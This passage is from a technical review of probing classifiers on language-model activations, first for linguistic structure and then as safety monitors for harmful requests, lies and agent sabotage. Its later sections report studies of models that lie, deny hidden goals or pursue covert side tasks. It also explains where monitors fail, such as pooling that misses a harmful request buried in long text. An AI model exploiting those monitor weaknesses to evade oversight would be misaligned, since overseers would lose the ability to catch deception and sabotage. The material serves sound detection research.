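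They compared six representations. BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa are transformers, whose activations for a word depend on its context. One-hot vectors, random vectors and fastText (word vectors learned from large amounts of text) give a word the same vector wherever it occurs. The tasks were to label a word's part of speech, to label the grammatical relation between two given words, and to parse a whole sentence by finding the word that each word depends on. The table gives hypervolumes for BERT and fastText, with accuracy on shuffled training labels as the measure of complexity.

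| Language | Part of speech: BERT / fastText | Relation: BERT / fastText | Parsing: BERT / fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Basque | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| Turkish | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.35 |
| Marathi | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.27 |

BERT has little or no advantage on parts of speech, because the word alone is usually enough to predict the label. A lookup table that returned each word's most common label in the training data was right for 72 to 87% of words, depending on the language, and for 58 to 68% of relations. FastText gives the probe only the word's identity, while a probe on BERT has to separate that identity from information about the context. BERT was also a single multilingual model here, which probably put it at a further disadvantage.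 Parsing depends on the whole sentence, and BERT was ahead on that task in every language except Marathi. This supports Pimentel and colleagues' call for harder tasks.

Which representation scores higher can depend on the measure of complexity. On Finnish parts of speech, fastText had a larger hypervolume than BERT under the nuclear norm (0.90 against 0.86) but a smaller one under rank (0.78 against 0.80). I trust the nuclear norm least for such comparisons because it depends on the scale of the vectors. A claim that one representation contains more grammar than another should hold under at least two measures.

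### Probing with part of the network

An ordinary probe adds a classifier to a network. Cao, Sanh and Rush (*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, 2021) instead removed parts of the network until what remained could do the task. They set some of BERT's weights to zero, left the rest at their trained values, and trained a standard output layer to produce the labels.

Gradient descent can't directly choose between keeping a weight and removing it. Cao and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by a random mask value between 0 and 1 and trained the distribution of that value. They stretched the distribution slightly beyond this range, then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so that a mask could be exactly 0 or exactly 1. A penalty on the probability of a nonzero mask kept the subnetwork small.

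They measured complexity as the number of bits needed to send the probe, with one bit for each mask. For all of BERT, this took 72 bits if each mask covered a whole matrix, 55,296 if it covered a neuron, and about 42 million if it covered a single weight. They compared these subnetwork probes with MLPs that had one hidden layer of limited rank. The subnetworks were more accurate at every complexity, even when they counted each MLP weight as only one bit. On parts of speech and parsing, subnetworks did well with 72 bits, while the MLPs' accuracy fell sharply at about 20,000 bits.

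The 72 bits don't include the output layer, which has about 12,000 weights for 16 parts of speech. The comparison is still fair because the MLP probes had the same kind of output layer, but the bit counts understate the size of both kinds of probe.

The next table compares the neuron-level subnetwork with the full-rank MLP. Scores are accuracy for tagging parts of speech and for parsing, and F1 for finding names of people, places and organisations.

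| Task | Trained BERT: subnetwork | Trained BERT: MLP | Random BERT: subnetwork | Random BERT: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | 86.9 | 76.7 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Names | 87.9 | 84.8 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the subnetwork probe is both better at finding properties and worse at learning tasks on its own. The scores on trained BERT support the first claim, but the second holds clearly only for names. When the researchers randomised BERT's layers but kept its trained word vectors, the two probes scored within 1.3 points of each other on every task.

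A subnetwork's success also means something different from an ordinary probe's, because removing weights changes the activations. It shows what pruning can make the trained weights do, which may differ from what the full network does. Pruning is itself a way of learning. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that adapted an image classifier to new tasks using masks alone. Monitoring with a subnetwork would also take a lot of compute, because the subnetwork needs its own run through the model.

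It can, however, show where in the network the useful weights are. The weights useful for tagging parts of speech were mostly in earlier layers than those for parsing, and the weights for recognizing names were in later layers still. In the network with random layers, the useful weights were spread evenly.

Some methods learn no new parameters. Belinkov describes work that feeds a model's attention weights into a standard parsing algorithm to recover a sentence's grammatical structure. He would place this method near the low end of the complexity axis, although the parsing algorithm adds some complexity.

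### The simplest probe or the best one

The frontier doesn't determine which of its probes to use, and researchers have disagreed about this since at least 2020. Those who prefer the simplest probe argue that a flexible one may have learned the task from the labels, so its success is better evidence of what the probe can learn than of what the network represents.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe, however complex. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the label T and the activation R,

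I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T|R) is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss on new data, in bits, equals H(T|R) plus a penalty for the probe's own errors, and this penalty is never negative. H(T) minus the loss is therefore at most the true information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23, so BERT's activations hold at least 3.38 bits. A simpler probe with a loss of 0.5 would give 3.11 bits, which is a worse estimate of the same quantity.

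On this view, it doesn't matter whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also question penalising a probe for memorising, as control tasks do, because learning a language involves memorising many words.

Their argument has a problem, which they point out themselves. By the data processing inequality, R can't hold more information about the label than the sentence S does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence could in principle be recovered from the activations, so R holds exactly as much information about the label as S. This applies to every layer, and also to an untrained network, as long as it keeps different sentences apart. A perfect probe would give the same result for all of them and would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. Neuroscientists call a similar problem "decoding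 from the retina" (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021, *Probing artificial neural networks*). A good enough decoder could identify objects from signals in the retina, but that wouldn't show that the retina recognises objects.

Real probes can miss information that a representation holds, as the experiments in *Information-Theoretic Probing* show. In theory, BERT holds at least as much information as fastText, because BERT's activation determines the word and the word determines the fastText vector. Yet on parts of speech, BERT was ahead in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits behind. (It was ahead in Marathi, where *Pareto Probing* found fastText ahead, but the Marathi test set has only 412 words.) The paper attributes the negative results to limited training data. The comparison therefore partly measured how easily a probe could learn from each representation,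 which is what supporters of simple probes want to know.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the distinction between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning the task is valid even in information-theoretic terms. They also compared the two sides' criteria for a good probe, selectivity and the information gained over a baseline. They found that the two criteria have the same errors apart from irrelevant terms and mostly favour the same probes in practice.

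One argument against choosing the simplest probe is that a linear probe can miss information that the activation holds. *Pareto Probing* cites Saphra and Lopez's objection that most networks are not trained to make information linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect them to do so.

The two sides are answering different questions. The best probe shows whether the property can be worked out from the activation at all, while a linear probe shows whether the network has already put it into a form that is easy to read. For example, if a network computes an exclusive-or only in a later layer, the best probe can recover it from the earlier layer but a linear probe can't. A company worried that stored activations could reveal its users' names should use the strongest probe it can train, because names that a linear probe misses might still be recoverable. A researcher who wants to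 know at which layer a model works out the answer to a sum learns more from a weak probe.

### Matching the probe to the purpose

Ivanova and colleagues criticise *Pareto Probing* for looking for a preferred type of probe without considering that researchers have different goals. The table adapts their advice and adds two practical cases, ranking models and detection.

| Aim | Probe to choose |
|---|---|
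| Find out whether anyone could predict the property | The most accurate one available |
| Find out whether the next layer could use it | One that can compute about as much as that layer |
| Test an idea about how the network arranges it | One with exactly that form, such as a line or a circle |
| Find activations to alter in an experiment | Any that works |
| Rank models or layers | A linear one, with a nonlinear one as a check |
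| Detect cases in use | The most accurate one on new kinds of data, within budget |

Researchers often use linear probes to test whether later layers could use a property. Ivanova and colleagues call this a reasonable approximation, but note that most steps between layers are nonlinear. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports the view that a probe should instead mirror the architecture of the network it examines. This makes sense as an upper limit on the probe's complexity, because an MLP probe as large as the next layer's own MLP can compute roughly what that layer could compute from a single activation. However, the probe's success wouldn't show that the layer does so.

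For experiments that alter activations, simpler probes might be more likely to find the features that affect behaviour, but Ivanova and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown this systematically.

When the aim is to rank models, the type of probe often matters little. *GENEB* (2026) compared linear probes with MLPs with 256 hidden units on 11 models of DNA sequences and 13 tasks. The MLPs raised the average Matthews correlation (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) by only 0.011, and the top five models stayed in the same order. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones but led to the same conclusions. In one model, the accuracy of both kinds of probe rose up to layer 20 and then fell.

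This doesn't always hold. *More than Correlation* (2023) trained probes to predict where places are from the activations of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Larger probes consistently beat linear ones, and the improvement was greater for GPT-Neo, so a comparison using only linear probes would have underrated it. Training one nonlinear probe as a check takes little compute. Belinkov also notes that a ranking that holds for accuracy can reverse for selectivity.

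### When there are few examples

With little training data, a complex probe can do worse than a simple one, even though it can represent more rules. For example, the full quadratic probe for subject-verb agreement did worse than the rank-one version when both had 4,000 training pairs.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, subtract the loss with the activation from the loss without it, as in usable information, but they do this for a probe trained on only N examples.

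At N = 0 the two losses are equal, so the information is zero. As N grows, the information approaches the ordinary mutual information if the probe family is flexible enough, and otherwise the usable information for that family. The faster the information rises, the easier the property is to extract. The information can also be negative, because a probe trained on few examples may find misleading patterns in the activations.

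Pimentel and Cotterell varied the number of examples, N, from one to an entire treebank, using probes with zero to two hidden layers. When the probes had few English examples for labelling grammatical relations, using the activations of the BERT-type models gave worse predictions than ignoring them. FastText embeddings improved predictions even then. Pimentel and Cotterell blame the high dimension of the BERT-type activations, which made it easy for the probes to overfit. They also disagree with the call for harder tasks in *Pareto Probing*, which they both co-wrote, because they think even labelling parts of speech is hard enough when the probe sees few examples.

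As a rough classical approximation, a probe's expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by about p/(2N), where p is its number of weights and N is the number of training examples. This assumes that the probe can represent the right rule, that it trains with no penalty on its weights, and that N is much larger than p. At d = 4,096, a rank-one quadratic has 8,195 more weights than a linear probe. With 100,000 examples, those weights add about 0.04 to the expected loss, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing. The product term is therefore worth including only if it lowers the best possible loss by more than 0.04. With a million examples, a reduction of 0.004 is enough.

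Few builders have that many labelled examples. With a few thousand, the formula no longer applies, and even the linear probe needs a penalty on its weights. It then helps to plot the frontier at several training sizes, such as a quarter, half and all of the data. If the complex probes are still closing the gap with the simpler ones at the largest size, collecting more labels may help more than changing the design.

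### When the aim is detection

A monitor's probe may do part of the computation itself, so a measure of memorising is no longer the natural choice for the horizontal axis. Kramár and colleagues plot error against running cost instead. The vertical axis should show the errors that matter in use, measured at the monitor's operating threshold on data from sources outside the training set.

The compute needed to run a more complex probe on a single activation is rarely enough to rule it out. For an activation of dimension d = 4,096, a linear probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, a rank-one quadratic about 12,000 and a full quadratic about 17 million. A language model with seven billion parameters needs roughly seven billion multiplications per token, so even the full quadratic adds only about 0.2%. The greater risk is that a flexible probe will overfit its training data.

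A common rule is to choose the simplest probe whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. If the best probe misses 10% of 500 held-out attacks, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a simpler probe that misses 11% is good enough. The builder can make the comparison more precise by counting only the attacks on which the two probes disagree. If the complex probe catches 20 attacks that the simple one misses, but misses 15 that the simple one catches, the difference could easily be due to chance.

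## What more expressive probes gain in detecting harmful requests and deception

More expressive probes have so far improved monitors only slightly or unreliably. In the most detailed test on harmful requests, polynomial terms raised F1 by at most 1.35 points, and in a test on lies they did not consistently help. A study of sabotage by AI agents found larger improvements, but only on some models, and the largest came from probes that also used more of the text.

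### A polynomial that can stop early

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, designed a polynomial probe that stops computing once its verdict is clear. They average a prompt's activations over its tokens to get one vector z, and their truncated polynomial classifier adds up terms of increasing degree:

score = w₀ + w·z + Q₂(z) + Q₃(z) + … + Q_N(z),

where each Q_k(z) = λ₁(u₁·z)ᵏ + … + λ_R(u_R·z)ᵏ has its own weights. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe.

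Lee and Kondor's low-rank probes multiply different weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, whereas each term here is a power of a single weighted sum. This symmetric form avoids storing separate weights for z₃z₇ and z₇z₃, which are the same product. At d = 4,096 and rank R = 64, each degree above the first adds 262,208 weights, so a probe of degree five has about 1.05 million. The symmetric form can still represent any product of two weighted sums a and b, because ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². At degree two, using only squares therefore at most doubles the rank needed.

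Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial one degree at a time. They first fit a logistic regression and freeze its weights. They then train only the degree-two terms to lower the loss of the combined score, freeze those as well, and move on to degree three. This trains each shortened version of the polynomial as a classifier in its own right. When they trained the whole polynomial at once, the shortened versions did not work reliably. The drawback of freezing is that the linear weights can't adjust when the degree-two terms are added.

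In use, the probe turns its score into a probability after each degree and stops if the probability is at most τ or at least 1 − τ. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, the linear part is −0.1 + 0.6z₁ + 0.2z₂, the degree-two part is 0.4(z₁ − z₂)², and τ is 0.2.

- A prompt with z = (1, −1.5) has a linear score of 0.2, or a 55% probability of being harmful, which is undecided. The degree-two part adds 0.4 × 2.5² = 2.5. The score is now 2.7 and the probability 94%, so the probe flags the prompt.
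- A prompt with z = (−3, −2) has a linear score of −2.3, or a probability of 9%. The probe lets it through without computing the square.

If the second prompt was in fact an attack, the higher-degree terms cannot correct the error, because the probe stops before computing them. Early stopping therefore allows corrections only where the linear part gave an uncertain score.

On Google's Gemma 3 27B, fairly high values of τ gave about the same F1 as the full polynomial with only slightly more weights per prompt than a linear probe. The saving is small in absolute terms because the probe runs only once, on an averaged activation. At d = 4,096, even the full polynomial needs only about a million multiplications per prompt, far fewer than the language model uses for a single token. Stopping early saves far more computation when the next stage is another language model.

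### Results on harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues tested the design on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many written to deceive a safety filter. They trained on about 69,000 prompts, validated on about 17,000 more, and tested on a separate set of about 1,700. For each of four language models, they chose between two layers using the validation data. The polynomials had degree five and rank 64. The MLP had about as many weights as the polynomial, and the bilinear probe used only products of two coordinates. The table gives test F1 as a percentage, averaged over five random seeds.

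| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial | Polynomial's gain over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe and the MLP on all four models, but its average gain over the linear probe was less than one point. The bilinear probe came within 0.07 points of the polynomial on Gemma and beat it on Llama, so terms above degree two did not always help. Oldfield and colleagues also note that performance often did not improve steadily as degrees were added, so computing more terms may make a monitor slightly weaker.

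Gains of this size are hard to tell from chance. With 1,700 test prompts, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Comparing two probes on the same prompts is more precise. Averaging over seeds removes the randomness in training but not in the choice of test prompts.

The choice of probe matters much less than the difference between validation and test data. On Gemma, the linear probe's F1 fell from 97.83 on validation prompts to 88.03 on test prompts. That drop of 9.8 points is about twelve times the polynomial probe's gain over the linear one. On the other three models, the linear probe fell by 10.2 to 11.9 points. The polynomial probe generalized no better, falling by 9.5 to 12.7 points across the four models. The validation prompts were a random fifth of the training collection, and they evidently resembled the training prompts more than the test prompts did.

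Validation scores also overstated the polynomial probe's advantage on Qwen3. It scored 1.85 points higher than the linear probe on validation data but only 0.04 points higher on the test set.

Oldfield and colleagues report larger gains for particular kinds of harm. On some models, the polynomial's accuracy on certain categories of harmful prompt was up to 10% higher than the linear probe's and up to 6% higher than an MLP's. These are the best results among many combinations of model and category, and the largest of many noisy differences is usually partly luck. In a category with 100 test prompts, a ten-point gain is a difference of ten prompts. A builder who cares about one category, such as requests for weapons, would need enough test prompts of that kind to check the gain.

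Another possible advantage of the polynomial over an MLP is that a builder can calculate how much each pair of coordinates contributed to the score. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the Gemma probe's score at degree two was 18.11, but the pairs that raised it most added only 0.005 each. Oldfield and colleagues concede that such explanations are hard for people to read. The contributions also change with the choice of coordinates, although the set of rules that a full polynomial family can represent stays the same.

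### Polynomial terms and lies

Lies are harder to label than harmful requests, because the same sentence can be honest from one model and a lie from another. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested them on four kinds of lie from a different benchmark:

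- **Convincing game:** the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- **Gender secret:** the model denies knowing the user's gender.
- **Harmful choice:** the model picks an answer it believes is wrong in a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge.
- **Denied knowledge:** the model denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task.

The mean-difference probe's weights are the average deceptive activation minus the average truthful one. The two-dimensional probe first projects the activation onto a plane, with one direction for truth and another for whether the statement is negated. The polynomial probe is a truncated polynomial classifier of degree two. Each cell gives three AUROC values, first for Mistral Small 3.1 at 20% and 66% of its depth, then for Gemma 2 27B at about 67%.

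| Probe | Convincing game | Gender secret | Harmful choice | Denied knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.76 / 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.40 / 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.31 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.13 / 0.35 |
| Mean difference | 0.62 / 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.62 / 0.31 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.19 / 0.37 |
| Two-dimensional | 0.73 / 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.41 / 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.64 / 0.32 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.15 / 0.38 |
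| Polynomial | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.38 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.16 / 0.12 / 0.54 |

On Mistral, the polynomial averaged 0.42 and logistic regression 0.47. On Gemma, the polynomial averaged 0.56 and logistic regression 0.50, but nine tenths of that lead came from the denied-knowledge lies, where the polynomial scored 0.54 and logistic regression 0.35. Logistic regression tended to rank these lies below honest answers, while the polynomial did little better than chance. Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests. They conclude that more expressive probes help only in some cases.

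Another result from the same study suggests that the probe's limited expressiveness was not the main obstacle. Moustafa and colleagues also asked each model "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No", and trained a logistic probe on the activation at the last token. Trained on DolusChat, this probe averaged 0.41 on Mistral's lies. When they instead trained it on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, it averaged 0.93. Both probes are linear and read the same kind of activation, so the difference comes from the training data. The 0.93 is optimistic, because a probe trained on part of a test set can use that set's quirks, but it means that a linear probe can separate most of these lies from honest answers if it is trained on the right examples.

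The experiment may also have put the polynomial probe at a disadvantage. Moustafa and colleagues trained on activations from single tokens and tested on activations averaged over the whole response, apparently for all the probes in the table. This makes little difference to a linear probe, because its score for the average activation is the average of its scores for the tokens. Squared terms don't have this property. If u·z is 3 at one token and −3 at the next, the average of the squares is 9, but the square of the average is 0. Training and testing on the same kind of activation would have been a better test of the polynomial terms.

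Replacing the activations with sparse autoencoder values didn't help either. On Gemma, this lowered the polynomial probe's average from 0.56 to 0.52 and the logistic probe's from 0.50 to 0.48.

### Larger probes and more data

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used about 150 times as much training data. Its dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the speaker has reason to believe is false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the text. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on 152,980 of the transcripts. All four use six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

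The linear ensemble trains a linear probe on the last token's activation at each of six layers and averages their outputs. The MLP ensemble does the same with MLPs that have 256 hidden units. The other two probes use every token of the last exchange. The covariance probe combines the six layers at each token, compresses the result into 64 numbers, and measures the average of those numbers and how they vary together across tokens. Because it multiplies the numbers within each token before averaging, it avoids the problem with squares of averaged activations. The axial probe is a small transformer that applies attention across tokens and across layers.

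The table gives the sizes for Qwen3.5-397B, whose activations have length 4,096, and the AUROC on FIBS validation examples. For the two ensembles, it lists the mean AUROC of the six single-layer probes.

| Probe | Weights | Validation AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| MLP ensemble | 6,294,534 | 0.956 |
| Covariance | 3,178,881 | 0.997 |
| Axial | 7,347,969 | 0.998 |

The main test was detecting sabotage in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent works on a task for a user and, in half of the episodes, also has instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score when the answer was "No" with its score when the answer was "Yes". The probe had to identify which steps came at or after the start of the side task.

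On most of the larger models, the four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear ensemble scored 0.89, the MLP ensemble 0.94 and the other two 0.98. The probes differed much more at a false positive rate of 1%, which is closer to the rate a monitor would run at. The next table gives the percentage of side-task steps that each probe caught at that rate.

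| Model | Linear ensemble | MLP ensemble | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7 | 23.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 29.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 64.5 | 61.2 |

The covariance probe caught almost four times as many steps as the linear ensemble on Kimi K3. But the linear ensemble, by far the smallest of the four, caught the most on Nemotron-3 Ultra. The covariance probe was best on four of the five Qwen3.5 models, and the axial probe was best on the fifth. These percentages may slightly overstate the probes' performance, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure false positives.

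Only the comparison between the two ensembles isolates expressiveness, because both read the same activations. The MLPs' detection rate was higher than the linear probes' by 14 points on Kimi K3, 12.5 on Nemotron-3 Super and 4.5 on Nano, but 6 points lower on Ultra. The covariance probe has about half as many weights as the MLP ensemble, so its large lead on Kimi K3 can't come from size. That lead probably comes from reading more tokens or from combining the layers before giving a score.

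The linear ensemble might also have done better with more thorough training. In the search for training settings, its loss fell from 0.62 to 0.34 as the learning rate rose to the highest value tried, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that a wider search would have lowered it further. The same was true of the MLPs. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the researchers could have ruled out undertraining in the linear ensemble by training each probe close to its optimum.

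The best probes also did slightly better than language models that read the agent's actions. On SHADE-Arena, the probes' AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest of those language models. On BashArena, a similar benchmark with system-administration tasks, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976.

### Lies that the text does not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. In one test, they found questions that a model always answered the same way, then gave it a hint that led it to change its answer. The covariance and axial probes consistently beat both ensembles at detecting these changed answers. In another test, models developed in China gave false answers to politically sensitive questions. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model, so a more expressive probe had almost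 no room to improve on a simpler one.

The last test used eight versions of a Qwen model that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The axial probe had to distinguish these false denials from true denials of goals the model did not have. Its median AUROC was 0.908, and it scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight versions. A baseline with no trained probe asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, then compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and to denying a lie. The baseline's median AUROC was 0.913.

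That baseline is close to a linear probe, because the difference between the log-probabilities of two tokens equals the difference between their scores, which are weighted sums of the final activation. The model's own output weights thus did about as well as an axial probe with 7.6 million trained weights. However, the best probe on each of the largest agents caught more sabotage than this baseline did at a 1% false positive rate.

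### Sample size, task, layer or model

Sample size explains part of the difference between the three studies. The polynomial did worse than logistic regression on Mistral with 1,000 training examples, but it gained about a point of F1 with 69,000. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small datasets, but they expect a polynomial or an MLP to need a stronger penalty on its weights when data is limited. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured the effect of sample size by training on subsets of FIBS. Going from 39,000 examples to the full set raised the linear ensemble's AUROC on sabotage by 0.003 to 0.007, depending on the model. It raised the MLP ensemble's AUROC by 0.175 on Kimi K3, so the MLPs would probably have ranked below the linear probes with the smaller set.

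Part of that jump may be due to poor training settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the settings using Qwen3.5-397B and applied them to every model, and on Kimi K3 the MLPs' settings were only the sixth best of the 32 tried. On the other two models in this experiment, the MLPs gained 0.005 and 0.006 from the extra data, about as little as the linear probes.

The choice of layer strongly affects a probe's score but doesn't explain when expressiveness helps. Moving the logistic probe on Mistral from 20% to 66% of the model's depth lowered its AUROC on harmful choice from 0.64 to 0.31 and raised it on gender secret from 0.40 to 0.56. The polynomial probe had a lower average than the logistic probe at both depths. On WildGuardMix, the same layer was best for every probe type on each model, so the polynomial probe's gains there didn't come from a better choice of layer.

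The effect of the task is harder to separate, because the study of lies had much less data than the study of harmful prompts and a larger gap between its training and test examples. Both studies of deception include denials of knowing a user's gender. Logistic probes trained on 1,000 examples scored between 0.40 and 0.56 on these denials, while the axial probe trained on FIBS scored 0.81 and 0.83 on two models that kept this knowledge secret. Probes can therefore detect this kind of lie in at least some cases, but the studies differed in their language models, their data and the tokens read, as well as in their probes.

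Even with the same task and training data, the gain varied between models. On the same prompts, the polynomial probe gained 0.04 points on Qwen3 and 1.35 on gpt-oss-20b. For detecting sabotage, the linear ensemble was the best of four probes on Nemotron-3 Ultra and the worst on Kimi K3. This may be because some networks have already combined the relevant features by the layers the probes read, leaving little for nonlinear terms to add, but none of the three studies tested this explanation.

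A builder therefore has to run the comparison on her own model. Training a polynomial probe one degree at a time makes this easy, because its frozen linear part is the linear probe she would have used otherwise. She can score the same outside data with and without the degree-two terms, and keep those terms only if they correct clearly more verdicts than they make wrong.

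## Combining token scores and passing doubtful texts to a larger model

A probe produces 10,000 scores for a text of 10,000 tokens, and a monitor has to pool them into one decision. The pooling method is therefore part of the decision rule. A monitor that averages the scores flags texts that are harmful on average, so it would miss a single request for malware in the middle of a long, innocent program. A monitor that takes the highest score would flag that program, because it flags texts that are harmful anywhere.

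### Five ways to pool

Let sⱼ be the probe's score for token j in a text of n tokens. The common methods are:

- Mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n.
- Moving average: mⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)mⱼ₋₁, starting from m₀ = 0. The text's score is the highest mⱼ.
- Attention: (e^(q₁)s₁ + … + e^(qₙ)sₙ)/(e^(q₁) + … + e^(qₙ)), where each qⱼ is another learned weighted sum of the token's activation.
- Maximum: the highest sⱼ.
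- Rolling window: the highest average over any w tokens in a row.

Suppose a text of n tokens contains 20 harmful tokens that score +6 each, the others score −2 each, and the threshold is 0. The mean score is then −2 + 160/n, which is positive only if the harmful tokens make up more than a quarter of the text. Suppose also that attention gives each harmful token e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of a harmless one. The 20 harmful tokens have a total weight of about 2,970, compared with 480 for the rest of a 500-token text and 9,980 for the rest of a 10,000-token text. The table gives the pooled scores when the harmful tokens are next to each other and when they are far apart.

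| Pooling | 500 tokens, together | 10,000 tokens, together | 10,000 tokens, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.68 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Attention | 4.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Rolling window, w = 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.2 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Attention pooling fails on the long text even though the probe scores every token correctly and gives more weight to the tokens that matter. A weighting factor of e¹⁰ would keep the score positive even at a million tokens, but training on short texts does little to push a probe toward such a large factor. The rolling window uses yet another rule, flagging this text only if some run of ten consecutive tokens contains at least three harmful ones.

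All five methods can run while a text is still arriving. Kramár and colleagues point out that even attention doesn't require going back over earlier tokens, because the monitor only has to keep the fraction's numerator and denominator as running totals and add each new token's contribution to both.

### What the maximum costs

The maximum token score doesn't fall as the text grows, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that a harmless text of 10,000 tokens sets off the monitor is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or 9.5%. For 500 tokens it is 0.5%, and for 900,000 tokens a false alarm is practically certain.

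Real token scores aren't independent. False alarms tend to cluster in the same texts, so the monitor flags a smaller share of texts than this calculation suggests. But a threshold that suits short texts will still be too low for long ones. Raising it would reduce false alarms but miss attacks with moderate scores. Averaging scores over a rolling window of ten tokens is a compromise, because a single stray token can't raise the average very far.

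### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues compared these methods as detectors of cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and some conversations of several turns, and chose thresholds using only short prompts. The long prompts appeared only in the test and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made each one by surrounding a short request with the contents of code repositories. The ordinary short traffic also differed between the splits. The training prompts came from one Google product, while the validation and test prompts came from another. Of these, the validation prompts were all non-coding and the test prompts were all coding.

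All the designs except the linear probes pass each token's activation through a small MLP before scoring it. They also have several heads, each with its own scores. MultiMax adds up the maximum score from each head. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column is a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most.

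| Classifier | Long harmless texts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5 | 99.1 | 13.7 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 87.9 | 10.0 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 7.8 | 0.4 | 15.3 | 30.5 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | 1.2 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
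| Design from automated search | 1.7 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 32.1 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 2.04 |

The researchers trained both linear probes with mean pooling and then switched one to a moving average, so the two differ only in pooling. The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, while the moving-average probe caught nearly all of them but flagged 13.6% of long harmless texts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Switching a trained attention probe to maximum pooling had a similar effect. It missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless texts.

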